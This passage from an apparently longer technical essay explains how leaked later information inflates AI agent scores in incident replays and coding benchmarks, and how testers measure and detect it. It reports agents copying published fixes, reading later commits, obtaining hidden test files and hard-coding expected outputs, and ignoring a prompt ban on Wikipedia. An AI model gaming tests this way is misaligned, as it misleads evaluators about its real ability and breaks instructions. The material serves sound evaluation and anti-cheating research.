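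Some evidence is also missing because nobody saved it, and the replay has to make this clear to the agent. For example, Cloud-OpsBench returns empty results for some queries whose results were not saved, and an agent could misread these as proof that a service had no errors. Diviner's tools distinguish a valid empty result from a failed query, and only the valid result can count against a hypothesis. A replay could similarly answer "not saved" instead of "no data" when the evidence was not saved.

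### Diviner's results

Ghosh and colleagues evaluated Diviner on live incidents and in replay. In the live investigations that had a reliable reviewed cause, it named the exact cause in 45% of cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. A judge later compared each saved investigation with the reviewed cause. Diviner had done its work before anyone wrote the postmortem, so these figures avoid the main problem with replay. But responders can send Diviner messages while it works, and those messages may have contributed to some of the correct answers.

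For the replay, the team ran Anthropic's Claude on past incidents with and without the Diviner system around it. Both versions received the same input from the time of the alert, and neither could read the incident discussion or the reviewed outcome. The team used saved tool responses where it had them. Diviner raised the mean score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points, to 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 20 points for the increase. It also cut the average running time by 52%. The scores for useful direction and for support from evidence did not clearly change.

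That comparison tests all of Diviner's parts together, including its skills and workflows. Ghosh and colleagues say that a valid replay restores the old versions of these, but their list of controls for this comparison doesn't mention them. If someone wrote a skill after studying one of the test incidents, Diviner had an advantage over Claude alone on that incident. Some of the 11 points could then come from hindsight, but the results don't show how many.

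Skills and workflows may be the most valuable part of Diviner. In groups of incidents where engineers had written them for their own services, using Diviner was associated with about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. Where engineers had not, the reduction was between 0% and 10%. These comparisons are observational, and the teams that wrote skills may also have differed in other ways. But if the skills account for most of the difference, the most useful part of the agent is also the most likely to contain hindsight about the incidents used to test it.

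### Why Meta uses replay to compare versions

Given the limits of replay, Ghosh and colleagues don't treat a replay score as an estimate of what Diviner would have scored live. Comparing two versions on the same saved evidence is safer. If a missing log makes an incident harder for both by about the same amount, the difference between their scores may be informative even if neither score is realistic.

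This reasoning fails if only one version has learned from the test incident. To update Diviner, the team drafts a new or revised skill from a failure. It then replays the relevant incidents with the old and new versions to check that the target cases improve and the others don't get materially worse. In these replays, the new skill must be the only intended change from after the incident. The skill's owner makes the final decision.

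When someone writes a new skill for an agent in response to an incident, rerunning that incident is a good test of whether the skill fixes the failure. Programmers do the same when they fix a bug and rerun the case that exposed it. The rerun can't establish that the skill will help with the next incident, because the skill's author already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

By the time of the paper, Meta had completed more than 100 of these update cycles and proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. The measured quality of updated skills rose by 20% to 40%, and Diviner's overall score for useful direction rose by about 5%. Ghosh and colleagues say these results don't prove that the updates improve future investigations, because few incidents had followed the changes and the mix of incidents may have shifted. To prove it, the team would have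 to compare the old and new versions on later incidents that it hadn't used to write or replay the updates.

### Memory and repeated incidents

Learning from earlier incidents is legitimate, and an agent that does it should get better at diagnosing faults it has seen before. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu et al., 2026) describes an agent called OpsHarness that revises its own procedures after each batch of incidents. On its second day at one company, an alert at 12:07 reported that lookups in a service kept failing. The agent ranked the true cause, a database synchronisation fault, third. An engineer confirmed the cause, and at 13:00 the agent turned the case into new diagnostic rules. When the same failure returned the next day, the agent ranked the right cause first and finished in under two minutes.

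The day-three result is fair because the rules existed before the failure came back. If a tester replayed the 12:07 alert from day two with the 13:00 rules in place, the agent would probably rank the right cause first again, but only because the rules gave it the answer.

Huang and colleagues avoid this in their main test by holding out the last 20% of cases in time order. Averaged over four models, the agent's first answer was right in 59.0% of these cases, compared with 41.4% when it couldn't revise itself. Most of its remaining errors were on faults it hadn't seen before, so its score depends on how often later cases repeat earlier ones. In one of the two public benchmarks, the builders injected a few types of fault into three test applications, so the amount of repetition reflects their choices rather than how often faults ordinarily recur.

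Real incidents often repeat too. Agrawal and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Incident Memory*, extracted common sequences of steps from 16,176 past incidents in a company's ticket log. Just 39 sequences matched, at least in part, 84.3% of 6,934 held-out incidents. The log had only nine kinds of step, such as reassigning a ticket or consulting the knowledge base, so a match doesn't mean that two incidents had the same cause. Even so, a tester who splits a log like this at random is likely to give the agent's memory incidents that closely resemble many of the test incidents, including some that happened after the test incidents.

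The records most closely related to an incident ticket are often about the same outage. Suppose a customer complains about the checkout page at 14:10 and the support team opens a second ticket, which an engineer closes on day 2 with the cause. If a tester removes only the original ticket from the agent's memory, the support ticket still gives the agent the answer. So does a July ticket that says "limit lowered again, same as the checkout incident in June". Removing everything written after 14:05 on day 1 eliminates both tickets, along with any later analysis of an older outage.

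Near-duplicate incidents in an agent's memory don't always raise its score. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved the raw histories of past incidents and solved fewer new ones than an agent with no memory. Incidents with similar symptoms could outrank those with the same cause, and many near-duplicates made the results less varied. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the memory is free of later incidents.

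### Why excluding an incident by name isn't enough

Developers of agents for machine learning competitions have had the same problem. Some systems remove the test competition from the agent's knowledge by name, but Jin and colleagues point out that this misses later editions with different names, such as the second round of their mathematics contest. They also warn that an agent that adds to its memory during the test can apply the reused winning code to the earlier round if it attempts the later one first. They conclude that the tasks need a chronological or causal order.

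They chose the causal order for their own benchmark, which excludes material only if the test competition could have influenced it, regardless of the material's date. A strictly chronological split would have required testing on the latest competition in each field. Some of those were impractical to run, so the benchmark would have lost useful material.

Chronological order is the better choice for most incident replays. After the checkout incident, the shop has a new alert, a revised runbook and engineers who check connection limits first, so it would be hard to argue that any later incident there is unaffected. Independent events can also reveal the answer. Suppose the cause had been a bug in the database software, which the software's maker discovered in July. The causal rule would allow another company's July report about that bug because the checkout incident did not lead to the report,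 but nobody could have read it in June.

An agent can still learn a lot under a strict split. Jin and colleagues held out 12 competitions and drew lessons from 148 others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lessons raised the agent's average score from 0.302 to 0.676. One held-out task was to forecast the electricity use and production of Estonian customers with solar panels. In one run without the lessons, the agent's model relied on figures that arrive two days late in real use, so its average error was 29 in the agent's own check but 234 in the real test. In a run with the lessons, the errors were 32 and 57. None of the related competitions was about energy, but the agent had learned from them to use a figure only from the date it became available.

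### Tuning on the test incidents

Developers can tune an agent to its test incidents even if the agent stores no record of them. For example, a developer might run the agent on 50 incidents, read the failures, change the prompt and run the agent again. After a few rounds, the prompt fits those 50 incidents better than it fits new ones.

Some of the improvement may be luck. Suppose a team tries five equally good prompts, each of which would solve 60% of incidents in the long run. On 50 incidents, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the five scores vary independently, on average the best will be about 68%, and a team that reports it will overstate its agent's success rate by about 8 points.

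In the Terminal-Bench study, Wang and colleagues tested automated tuning, in which a model reads an agent's earlier attempts and their results, then rewrites the agent's harness (everything around the agent's model, such as prompts, tools and memory). When they tuned and scored the harness on the same tasks, the average success rate over three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When they tuned it on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 more and scored it on the remaining 34, the average was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

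The gain on the tuned tasks was only 2.1 points, and each figure is an average of two runs, so this isn't strong evidence of large inflation. But it shows that a gain on the tuned tasks can fail to carry over to others. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which such gains shrank sharply or vanished on new tasks.

Huang and colleagues found a larger effect with incidents. They ran OpsHarness through a stream of cases and let it revise itself after each of 12 batches. In the full version, a revision had to help on the cases that prompted it and do no harm on a separate sample of past cases. Another version had only the first requirement.

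| Version | Accuracy in the last batch |
|---|---|
| Revisions checked on separate cases | 0.83 |
| No revisions | 0.43 |
| Revisions checked only on the cases that prompted them | 0.33 |

In one cycle without the separate check, the agent gave network signals more weight because it had repeatedly missed network faults. This helped with those cases, but in the next batch it blamed the network for processor and memory faults that it had previously diagnosed correctly. A team that looked only at the original cases would have counted the change as an improvement.

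The usual remedy is to tune on one set of incidents and test on another, as Seegers and colleagues did with Volvo's mining trucks. Their agents also load background files that list harmless warnings and rules of thumb. Even with separate sets, such files can contain a lesson from a test incident, because the engineers who write them may have worked on it. It is safer to also keep the sets in time order. The shop could fill the agent's memory with incidents up to April, tune the prompts on those from May, freeze the agent, and test it on June's. If the team then reads the June failures and changes the prompt, June's incidents become part of the tuning set, and the next test needs incidents from July.

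Separate tuning and test sets don't help with a shortcut that works on both. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts tied to one task, which fail on new tasks, from those tied to how a benchmark runs all its tasks, which keep working. For example, if every snapshot is as narrow as Datadog's early ones, an agent tuned on the May incidents can learn to blame whichever service returns data, and it will do just as well on the June incidents. To expose such a shortcut, the tester has to change the set-up as well as the incidents, for instance by saving data from many healthy services, and check whether the agent keeps its advantage.

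## When later information inflates a score

An agent's score may be accurate even if the replay contains the checkout postmortem, because the agent might never open the file, or might open it only after working out that someone cut the connection limit. A tester has to establish four premises to conclude that later information inflated a score.

| Premise | In the checkout replay | How to test it |
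|---|---|---|
| The information was reachable | The shop's search tool returns the postmortem | Search for it with the agent's own tools |
| The agent obtained it | The agent opened the postmortem and read the cause | Read the transcript of the run |
| It turned failures into successes | Without the postmortem, the agent blames the network | Run the same case again with the postmortem removed |
| The deployed agent would not have it | Nobody wrote the postmortem until day 7 | Compare its availability time with the decision time |

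If any of these is false, the argument fails. It is hardest to show that the information turned failures into successes, because that depends on what the agent would have done without it. For example, DistDebug-Bench's drop in flagged attempts shows that agents came across later commits, but not that those commits raised their scores.

### Finding an answer without needing it

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, measured several of these steps separately. They ran three freely downloadable models on the 300 coding tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task, with and without network access. The same three models then served as a panel of judges, reading every transcript for shortcuts such as downloading the published fix. These are the results for one of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with the network on:

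| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Tried a shortcut | 90.1% |
| Obtained something that helped | 79.2% |
| Obtained something that helped and passed the tests | 72.1% |
| Passed the tests, with or without a shortcut | 89.6% |

With the network off, the model solved 76.9% of the tasks, 12.7 points lower than with web access. Subtracting every success that involved a shortcut would instead suggest that it could solve only 17.5%.

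The model still tried a shortcut in 91.0% of the offline runs, and the judges found that shortcuts had contributed to a pass in 26.3%. The team had removed later commits from the containers, but the model could still write code that it remembered from training. The 12.7 points therefore measure only the effect of cutting off web access.

Agents can benefit even less from the answers they find. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave medical exam questions to agents that search the web. For 60 of 100 questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 97% without search, which left at most 3 points to gain, and 99% with search, so search of any kind added only 2 points.

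### Calculating inflation

An ordinary run leaves the known leakage routes open, and a strict run closes them. Inflation is the success rate in ordinary runs minus the success rate in strict runs on the same cases:

inflation = *S*(ordinary) − *S*(strict)

Suppose a team replays 100 incidents. The agent retrieves the answer in 60 of them and solves all 60, but it would have solved 45 of those anyway. It also solves 25 of the other 40, where it retrieves nothing.

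| Incidents | Number | Solved in ordinary runs | Solved in strict runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieves the answer but doesn't need it | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Agent retrieves the answer and needs it | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Agent doesn't retrieve the answer | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 100 | 85 | 70 |

The retrieved answers inflate the score by 15 points, not 60. Marking all 60 of them wrong would lower the score to 25%, much further from the agent's real ability of 70% than the original 85%.

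The two success rates must be measured on the same cases because agents don't retrieve answers at random. In the medical study, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research answered 88.0% of the questions on one exam correctly when its searches turned up pages connected with the benchmark, and 92.8% when they didn't. The leak probably didn't make the agent worse. The agent may have searched more on questions it found hard, and so come across more of those pages.

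Chance also matters, since an agent may solve an incident on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose that, in strict runs on 100 incidents, the agent fails 20 it solved earlier and solves 5 it failed earlier. The difference is again 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24. A team with only 20 incidents would struggle to distinguish moderate inflation from none.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) give a real example of this calculation in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. While revising SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks, they found that a leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The 114 it lost were about a third of the successes that involved copying, and 15.6% of all the tasks.

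Those 114 probably overstate the inflation slightly. A model that solves a task on four attempts out of five will sometimes succeed the first time and fail the second, even if nothing else changes. A full comparison would also rerun the tasks the model failed, because it might solve some of them the second time.

### Cursor's study

The best-known comparison of ordinary and strict runs comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the company first built an agent to audit 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (Opus 4.8 Max). The auditor saw the problem and the whole transcript but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out.

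In 57% of attempts, the model found the published fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later commits in the repository. A few agents had more direct help. One found a copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference fix. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

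Cursor then reran the tests with the repository's history sealed and the network closed, except for package registries.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, ordinary to strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, ordinary to strict |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% to 73.0% | 91.16% to 82.03% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% to 54.0% | 79.15% to 71.60% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | Fell by under 1 point | 76.33% to 76.06% |

In one case, an agent was given a task based on a 2019 bug report about jq, a command-line program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but the builders had created the container after the bug was fixed, so jq worked correctly. Before seeing any part of the fix, the agent inferred that one existed and started looking for it instead of deriving its own.

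The same thing could happen if a replay of a checkout incident returned today's corrected connection limit. The corrected value would hide the cause, and it could also lead the agent to guess that the incident was over and search for the postmortem.

### Why retrieval was more common than the score loss

If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1% score, about 637 of the 731 succeeded, and about 400 of those used a retrieved fix. In strict runs, the score fell by 14.1 points, or only about 103 tasks. So the model could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those 400 tasks without retrieving a fix.

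Agents look up easy fixes as well as hard ones, probably because a web search may take seconds where a diagnosis takes many minutes, and an agent can't predict which tasks it will fail. Engineers also look up fixes for bugs they could have solved themselves, so a lookup doesn't show that the agent couldn't have solved the task without it.

Inflation also seems to depend on the agent's effort setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points in strict runs at its highest setting but between 3.8 and 5.2 at the three lowest. An agent that works longer has more time to find the fix, so one inflation figure can't represent a model at every setting.

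### What else the difference measures

Cursor's strict runs removed more than leaked fixes. A developer could have read a library's manual, looked at older commits or searched for an error message, and the agents lost most of those options too. An agent that failed for lack of a manual would widen the gap between ordinary and strict runs, even though no later information was involved. Some leakage may also have remained, because a package registry can distribute a version of the software released after the fix. The 14.1-point gap could therefore overstate or understate the inflation. Jain calls it a proxy for the combined effect of closing the leakage routes.

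Ludwig and colleagues tried to reduce shortcuts without blocking web access. They told agents to develop their own solutions inside the repository and not to use published fixes, later commits or remembered code.

| Model | Network on, usual prompt | Network off, usual prompt | Network on, told not to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
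| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Agents that had network access but were told not to copy did at most slightly better than agents without access. This suggests that legitimate browsing helped little on these tasks and that most of the drop in score came from losing shortcuts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because agents told to work inside the repository may also have stopped making legitimate searches.

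The instruction also greatly changed the agents' behaviour. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried a shortcut in 90.1% of runs with the usual prompt and 13.8% with the new one. In contrast, a model made more attempts to find the fix when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. An inflation figure therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and a team that changes the prompt has to measure it again.

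Faulty tasks complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose hidden tests required something that the instructions didn't mention. In one, a program had to report a name for an application when it couldn't read the application's own name. The instructions led agents to answer "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample".

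An agent can pass such a task by copying the reference fix, but may fail with a reasonable solution of its own. Copying inflates the score, but the strict score is also wrong because it counts those reasonable solutions as failures. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained after repairs, with no network access except to the model itself. Some of the 27% of tasks that Opus 4.8 Max failed in Cursor's strict runs may have been impossible to pass fairly.

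Cursor's results could both hurt and help its business. The company reported the largest score drop on SWE-bench Pro for its own model, Composer 2.5, which does little to help it sell the model. But it also promotes CursorBench, its own test built from private code, and doubts about public benchmarks make that test more attractive.

All of these results come from coding tasks. Opus 4.8 Max found most of its fixes on the public web, where a company's private postmortems wouldn't normally appear. An incident agent might find the answer in an old ticket or an internal document, but that wouldn't necessarily also raise its score by 14 points.

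### Does leakage cancel out when agents are compared?

A team choosing between two agents might not care whether both scores are too high. If leakage adds 10 points to each, the better agent still scores higher.

The best evidence for this view concerns training contamination. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 public models by their answers to published test questions, then by their answers to reworded versions. A model that has memorised a question should do worse on the reworded version. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places.

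The order held because the models had benefited by similar amounts. Xiao and Cheng then added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, and one of these fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark when the questions were reworded. Most of the 47 public models were also from older families, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and they answered without searching for information.

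Agents that can search differ much more in how they use a leak. Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual cover 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in ordinary runs, where the leaks were open, and last in strict runs, where they were closed. Opus 4.6 Max rose from fifteenth to eighth. Composer 2.5 scored 2.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 Max in the ordinary runs and 4.5 points lower in the strict ones.

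Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models exploit leaks far more than older ones, although OpenAI's models generally showed smaller gaps. That trend may not continue. When Dan and colleagues left the network open on their repaired tasks, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Opus 5 worked through a different tool and the clearer tasks may have given it less reason to search. Still, a team can't use an agent's release date to estimate how much its score is inflated.

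Training contamination can also affect some models more than others. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. After answering a question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, though none had appeared in its input. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of the four.

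That calculation wrongly subtracts 60 points instead of 15, because it assumes that the model couldn't have answered any leaked question by itself. On one programming test, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.66%, which is surely far below its real ability. Even so, its lead isn't secure, because it was only 5.16 points ahead of the next model's original score and the correction removed 16.62. If the other models' scores were accurate, ERNIE would need to have been able to earn more than about two-thirds of the removed points unaided to keep first place.

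### A case with little effect

*ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that do academic research. It takes research questions from published papers, asks agents to find the relevant literature and write a report, and scores each report against true-or-false statements about the original paper. Later papers that cite the original could reveal its findings, so the team ran OpenAI's research agent with and without a limit on publication dates and found that the limit hardly changed the results.

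| Measure | No date limit | Date limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 25.18% | 25.27% |
| Reasoning accuracy | 59.94% | 59.41% |

The retrieval result is weak evidence about inflation, because an agent gets credit for finding the original paper or the works it cites, so later papers are more likely to lower this score than raise it. Later papers could help with the true-or-false statements, but the difference there was only about half a point, possibly because the task includes finding and reading the original paper, after which an agent has little to learn from a later summary.

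The date limit was also only an instruction in the prompt, so the agent could still open later papers. Guo and colleagues don't report how often it did. If it ignored the limit, the two runs were almost the same test. Agents sometimes ignore such instructions. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) asks agents to write encyclopedia articles, and its prompt prohibited access to Wikipedia, but some models used it.

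*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on biomedical studies, builds the date limit into its search tools instead. The tools apply the cutoff to each search, recheck every returned date and remove links to later papers that cite the study. None of the 8,071 records they returned had a date after the cutoff. A small difference in score between ordinary runs and runs with those tools would be better evidence that later papers don't inflate scores.

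### Deployed agents also have the web and old postmortems

A strict run can look unfair because a deployed agent could normally search the web and read about past incidents. Adams and colleagues similarly object to blocking the web for coding agents, because searching for context is an important part of the work. In one of their examples, an agent that had to reproduce an image-rendering program found a similar program on another author's website and used it for inspiration, without copying a solution to the task. They don't consider this outright cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is a valuable skill.

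*KRCA* (2026) describes an agent for root cause analysis that became less accurate when its developers disabled its memory of historical cases. If a strict run erased that kind of memory, the agent's score would fall even in a replay with no leakage, and the tester would mistake the benefit of experience for inflation.

But an old incident rarely contains the whole answer to a new one. Ghosh and colleagues studied repeated failures with the same symptom at Meta. The same comparisons and diagnostic checks were useful each time, but the affected service, recent changes and traffic source differed. In the checkout incident, the March postmortem might lead an agent to check the database connections, but the agent would learn only from the checkout postmortem that someone had cut the limit from 200 to 20.

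Sometimes the complete answer is already available. If a bug in the database software had caused the incident, and the software's maker had published a fix a month earlier, an agent that found the fix on day 1 would have done its job well. A coding agent repairing a company's copy of an open-source program may also find that the program's developers have already fixed the bug. Finding that fix is cheating only if the test is meant to put the agent in the position of the developers who had to write it.

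The objection therefore justifies keeping the agent's tools, but not letting them return later information. For the checkout replay, the strict run should keep web search, the agent's memory and the March postmortem, all as they stood at 14:05. The ordinary run would use the same tools without the 14:05 cutoff. If the agent did better in the ordinary run by more than chance would explain, the team could attribute the difference to later information rather than to the loss of a search tool.

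## How to detect leakage

A strict run blocks only the leakage routes the tester already knows. To find the others, the tester can inspect the replay before any agent runs, then study what the agent did, and then test the agent on incidents where little or no leakage is possible.

### Checking every input

The tester first lists everything in the decision context, including the container's software, the alert rules and the agent's own prompts and memory. Each item needs both its availability time and the build date of the version that the replay uses.

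| Item in the replay | First available | This version built | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency alert | Day 1, 14:02 | Day 1, 14:02 | Keep it |
| Change-log entry | Day 1, 14:20 | Day 1, 14:20 | Hide it until 14:20 |
| Export of metrics up to 14:05 | Day 1, by 14:05 | Day 8 | Look for later corrections |
| Checkout container | Before day 1 | Day 9 | Check whether it contains the fix |
| Agent's prompt | Before day 1 | Day 10 | Compare it with the old prompt |

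An item is a leak if the agent can read it at 14:05 in the replay but it first became available later. A late build date is only a warning, because an export from day 8 may contain exactly the numbers that responders saw on day 1. A tester who rejected every item with a late build date would have almost nothing left to replay.

This check misses records with wrong dates, such as edited web pages that get past search engines' date filters. It also misses anything the tester forgot to list. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, found that agents had discovered the solution to one security challenge in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

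The tester should therefore also search for the answer with the agent's own tools and permissions. In the checkout replay, useful search terms would include "connection limit", the fix commit's identifier and the postmortem's title. A hit isn't necessarily a leak, since the database manual also mentions connection limits, but each hit takes only a minute to check.

A more thorough test is to tell an agent to cheat. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) suggest giving the agent a budget, such as $10,000, and treating the environment as effectively secure if the agent spends it all without managing to cheat. They accept that this doesn't guarantee security. Still, it is better than waiting for an ordinary agent to stumble on a leak, because the leak of later commits in SWE-bench went unreported for more than a year.

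### Searching for lookup keys

A lookup key is a string, such as a ticket number, that leads directly to the record of how an incident ended. If a key the tester hid appears in a transcript, the agent has probably accessed something it shouldn't have.

To detect leakage in DistDebug-Bench, Jiang and colleagues used a program that searched the agent's visible reasoning, its tool requests and the tools' output for the bug's issue number, either in full ("ZooKeeper-2845") or as digits alone ("2845"). They replaced flagged attempts until each bug had three clean ones. If any matches remained, they also inspected the workspace for exposed identifiers or fixes.

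None of the matches were in the agents' visible reasoning, so a tester who searched only the reasoning for issue numbers would have found no leak.

Searching for digits alone can cause false alarms, because a number such as 2845 might also be a line number. The search also misses an agent that finds the fix by its subject, or one that learned the fix in training and doesn't need to look it up.

The prompts for two other agent programs, Codex CLI and OpenCode, included the issue number. In 34 of their 1,440 attempts, the agent searched the workspace for the number, but it never retrieved the fix. So an agent can search for the issue number without gaining anything, provided that the workspace is clean.

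Web addresses can also serve as keys. An earlier method looked for visits to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, who tested web-searching agents on medical exam questions, point out that this method misses the same answers on forums and in question banks, and raises a false alarm when a page has the questions but not the answers. A search for the address of the checkout postmortem would likewise miss a copy that someone had pasted into another ticket.

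### What to do with flagged attempts

Discarding a flagged attempt removes a leaked answer but can also bias the score. Suppose an agent recognises the cause of an incident immediately in half of its attempts. In the other half it gets stuck, searches for the ticket number and copies the fix. Without the leak it would succeed 50% of the time. If the tester reruns each flagged attempt until a clean one appears, only the attempts where the agent didn't get stuck will count, and it will score 100%.

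Marking flagged attempts as failures gives the correct 50% in this example. But it would give far too low a score to an agent that looks up fixes it doesn't need, as many coding agents do.

The 34 attempts that searched for the issue number scored lower than other attempts by the same model and program. Agents may search for the number when they are stuck, in which case discarding those attempts would have raised the average. The attempts may also have involved harder bugs.

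The more attempts a tester replaces, the larger the possible bias. After Jiang and colleagues removed the later commits, they flagged only 4 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts, so replacing those can't have changed its average by more than about 1.1 points. Replacing 102 attempts could have changed it by up to about 28 points.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends discarding cheating attempts if they are rare, and adding an automatic check that marks them as failures if they are common. If a leak is common, closing it and rerunning every attempt is even better, because the tester then doesn't have to choose which attempts to keep.

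### CAISI's transcript review

A fixed rule, such as a search for issue numbers, finds only what its author anticipated. A language model can read a whole transcript and flag shortcuts that nobody had listed, which people can then check.

CAISI published the results of such a review in late 2025. One problem CAISI looked for was solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task using information that the testers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. According to CAISI's *Background*, the test measures the wrong thing whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

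CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review in which three language models read each transcript separately. Each model received the task's score, its intended solution, and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The models rated their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported findings with an average confidence of at least 5. People confirmed every reported case of successful cheating.

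| Test | Tasks | What the agent found | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges from past competitions) | 40 | Answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | A newer version of the code | o3: 2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 read newer code on GitHub or installed the latest release and opened its source files. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later commits, but CAISI found no case of it viewing the fix for the bug it was working on.

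Introducing CAISI's study, Hamin and Edelman report successful solution contamination in 0.3% of Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. Both figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases, and both describe models from 2025 and earlier. Cursor's audit found that a newer model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts at a similar test, so CAISI's low rates don't justify skipping the review for a current agent.

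CAISI advises starting with reviewers that flag too much, such as every web search, then having people read the flags and refine the reviewers' instructions. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on security challenges.

In the checkout replay, a reviewer who knew the solution could look for facts that the agent states before it has seen them. If the agent says that someone cut the limit from 200 to 20, but no earlier tool output contains those numbers, it must have guessed them, remembered them or obtained them from a source missing from the transcript.

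### How accurate the reviewers are

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) measured how often AI reviewers are right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,081 transcripts from five benchmarks and looked for signs that the agent had access to the answer. People graded 333 of the transcripts, and the researchers adjusted the results to represent the whole set.

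| Reviewer | Leaks that it flagged | Clean transcripts that it passed | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% |
| A flag from either | 75% | 80% | 37% |

Suppose 100 of a team's 1,000 transcripts contain a leak. If people check every transcript that either model flags, they will find 75 of the leaks and have to read 180 false alarms. The models' true accuracy may be somewhat lower than this, because the human graders could see the models' verdicts before giving their own.

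Many false alarms occurred because the models lacked context. They flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a security test in which looking for hidden information is part of the task. GPT-5.4 also mistook ordinary conversation with a simulated customer for a leak. In an incident replay, a reviewer might flag an agent for reading the March postmortem, even though the agent is allowed to read it.

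Other cases are hard even for people to judge. One CVE-Bench agent used an application's secret key without looking for it first, apparently because it remembered the key from training. Neither the models nor the human grader could decide whether this was a clear violation or a fair use of public knowledge.

A review that finds no leaks is stronger evidence when it covers more transcripts. If a share *r* of transcripts contains a leak and the reviewer catches a share *s* of those, the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ. Mohl and colleagues assume that human reviewers catch 80% of leaks. If 5% of transcripts contained a leak, the chance of finding none in 75 would be 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%, so finding none is reasonable evidence that the leak rate is lower. For an AI reviewer that catches only half of leaks, they recommend about 120 transcripts. With only 20 transcripts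 and a 5% leak rate, human reviewers would find no leaks 44% of the time.

Testers can also use a reviewer's miss rate to correct their results. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on AI judges of agents that handle transactions, argues that a measured miss rate should change the reported figure, not just appear beside it. For example, if people confirm 75 leaks and the reviewer is known to miss 25% of leaks, the best estimate of the total is 100. This works only if the reviewer is about as accurate on the new transcripts as on those used to measure its miss rate, and Mohl and colleagues found large differences between benchmarks.

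Even a confirmed leak may not have changed the result. *Glasseek* (2026) describes an agent that searched the web during a test and found a public correction to the answer for its question. The grader still marked the agent's answer wrong, for unclear reasons. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) therefore counts access to hidden answers as a violation only if the agent made unauthorised, material use of them.

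Transcripts can also be incomplete. If an agent runs a script that reads the postmortem but prints only "done", the postmortem's text won't appear in the transcript. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend recording file access and tool use from outside the agent's environment, which would show that the script opened the file.

### Planting a false record

A reviewer may see that an agent opened the postmortem but not whether its diagnosis depended on it. One test is to replace the postmortem with a false one and check whether the diagnosis changes to match.

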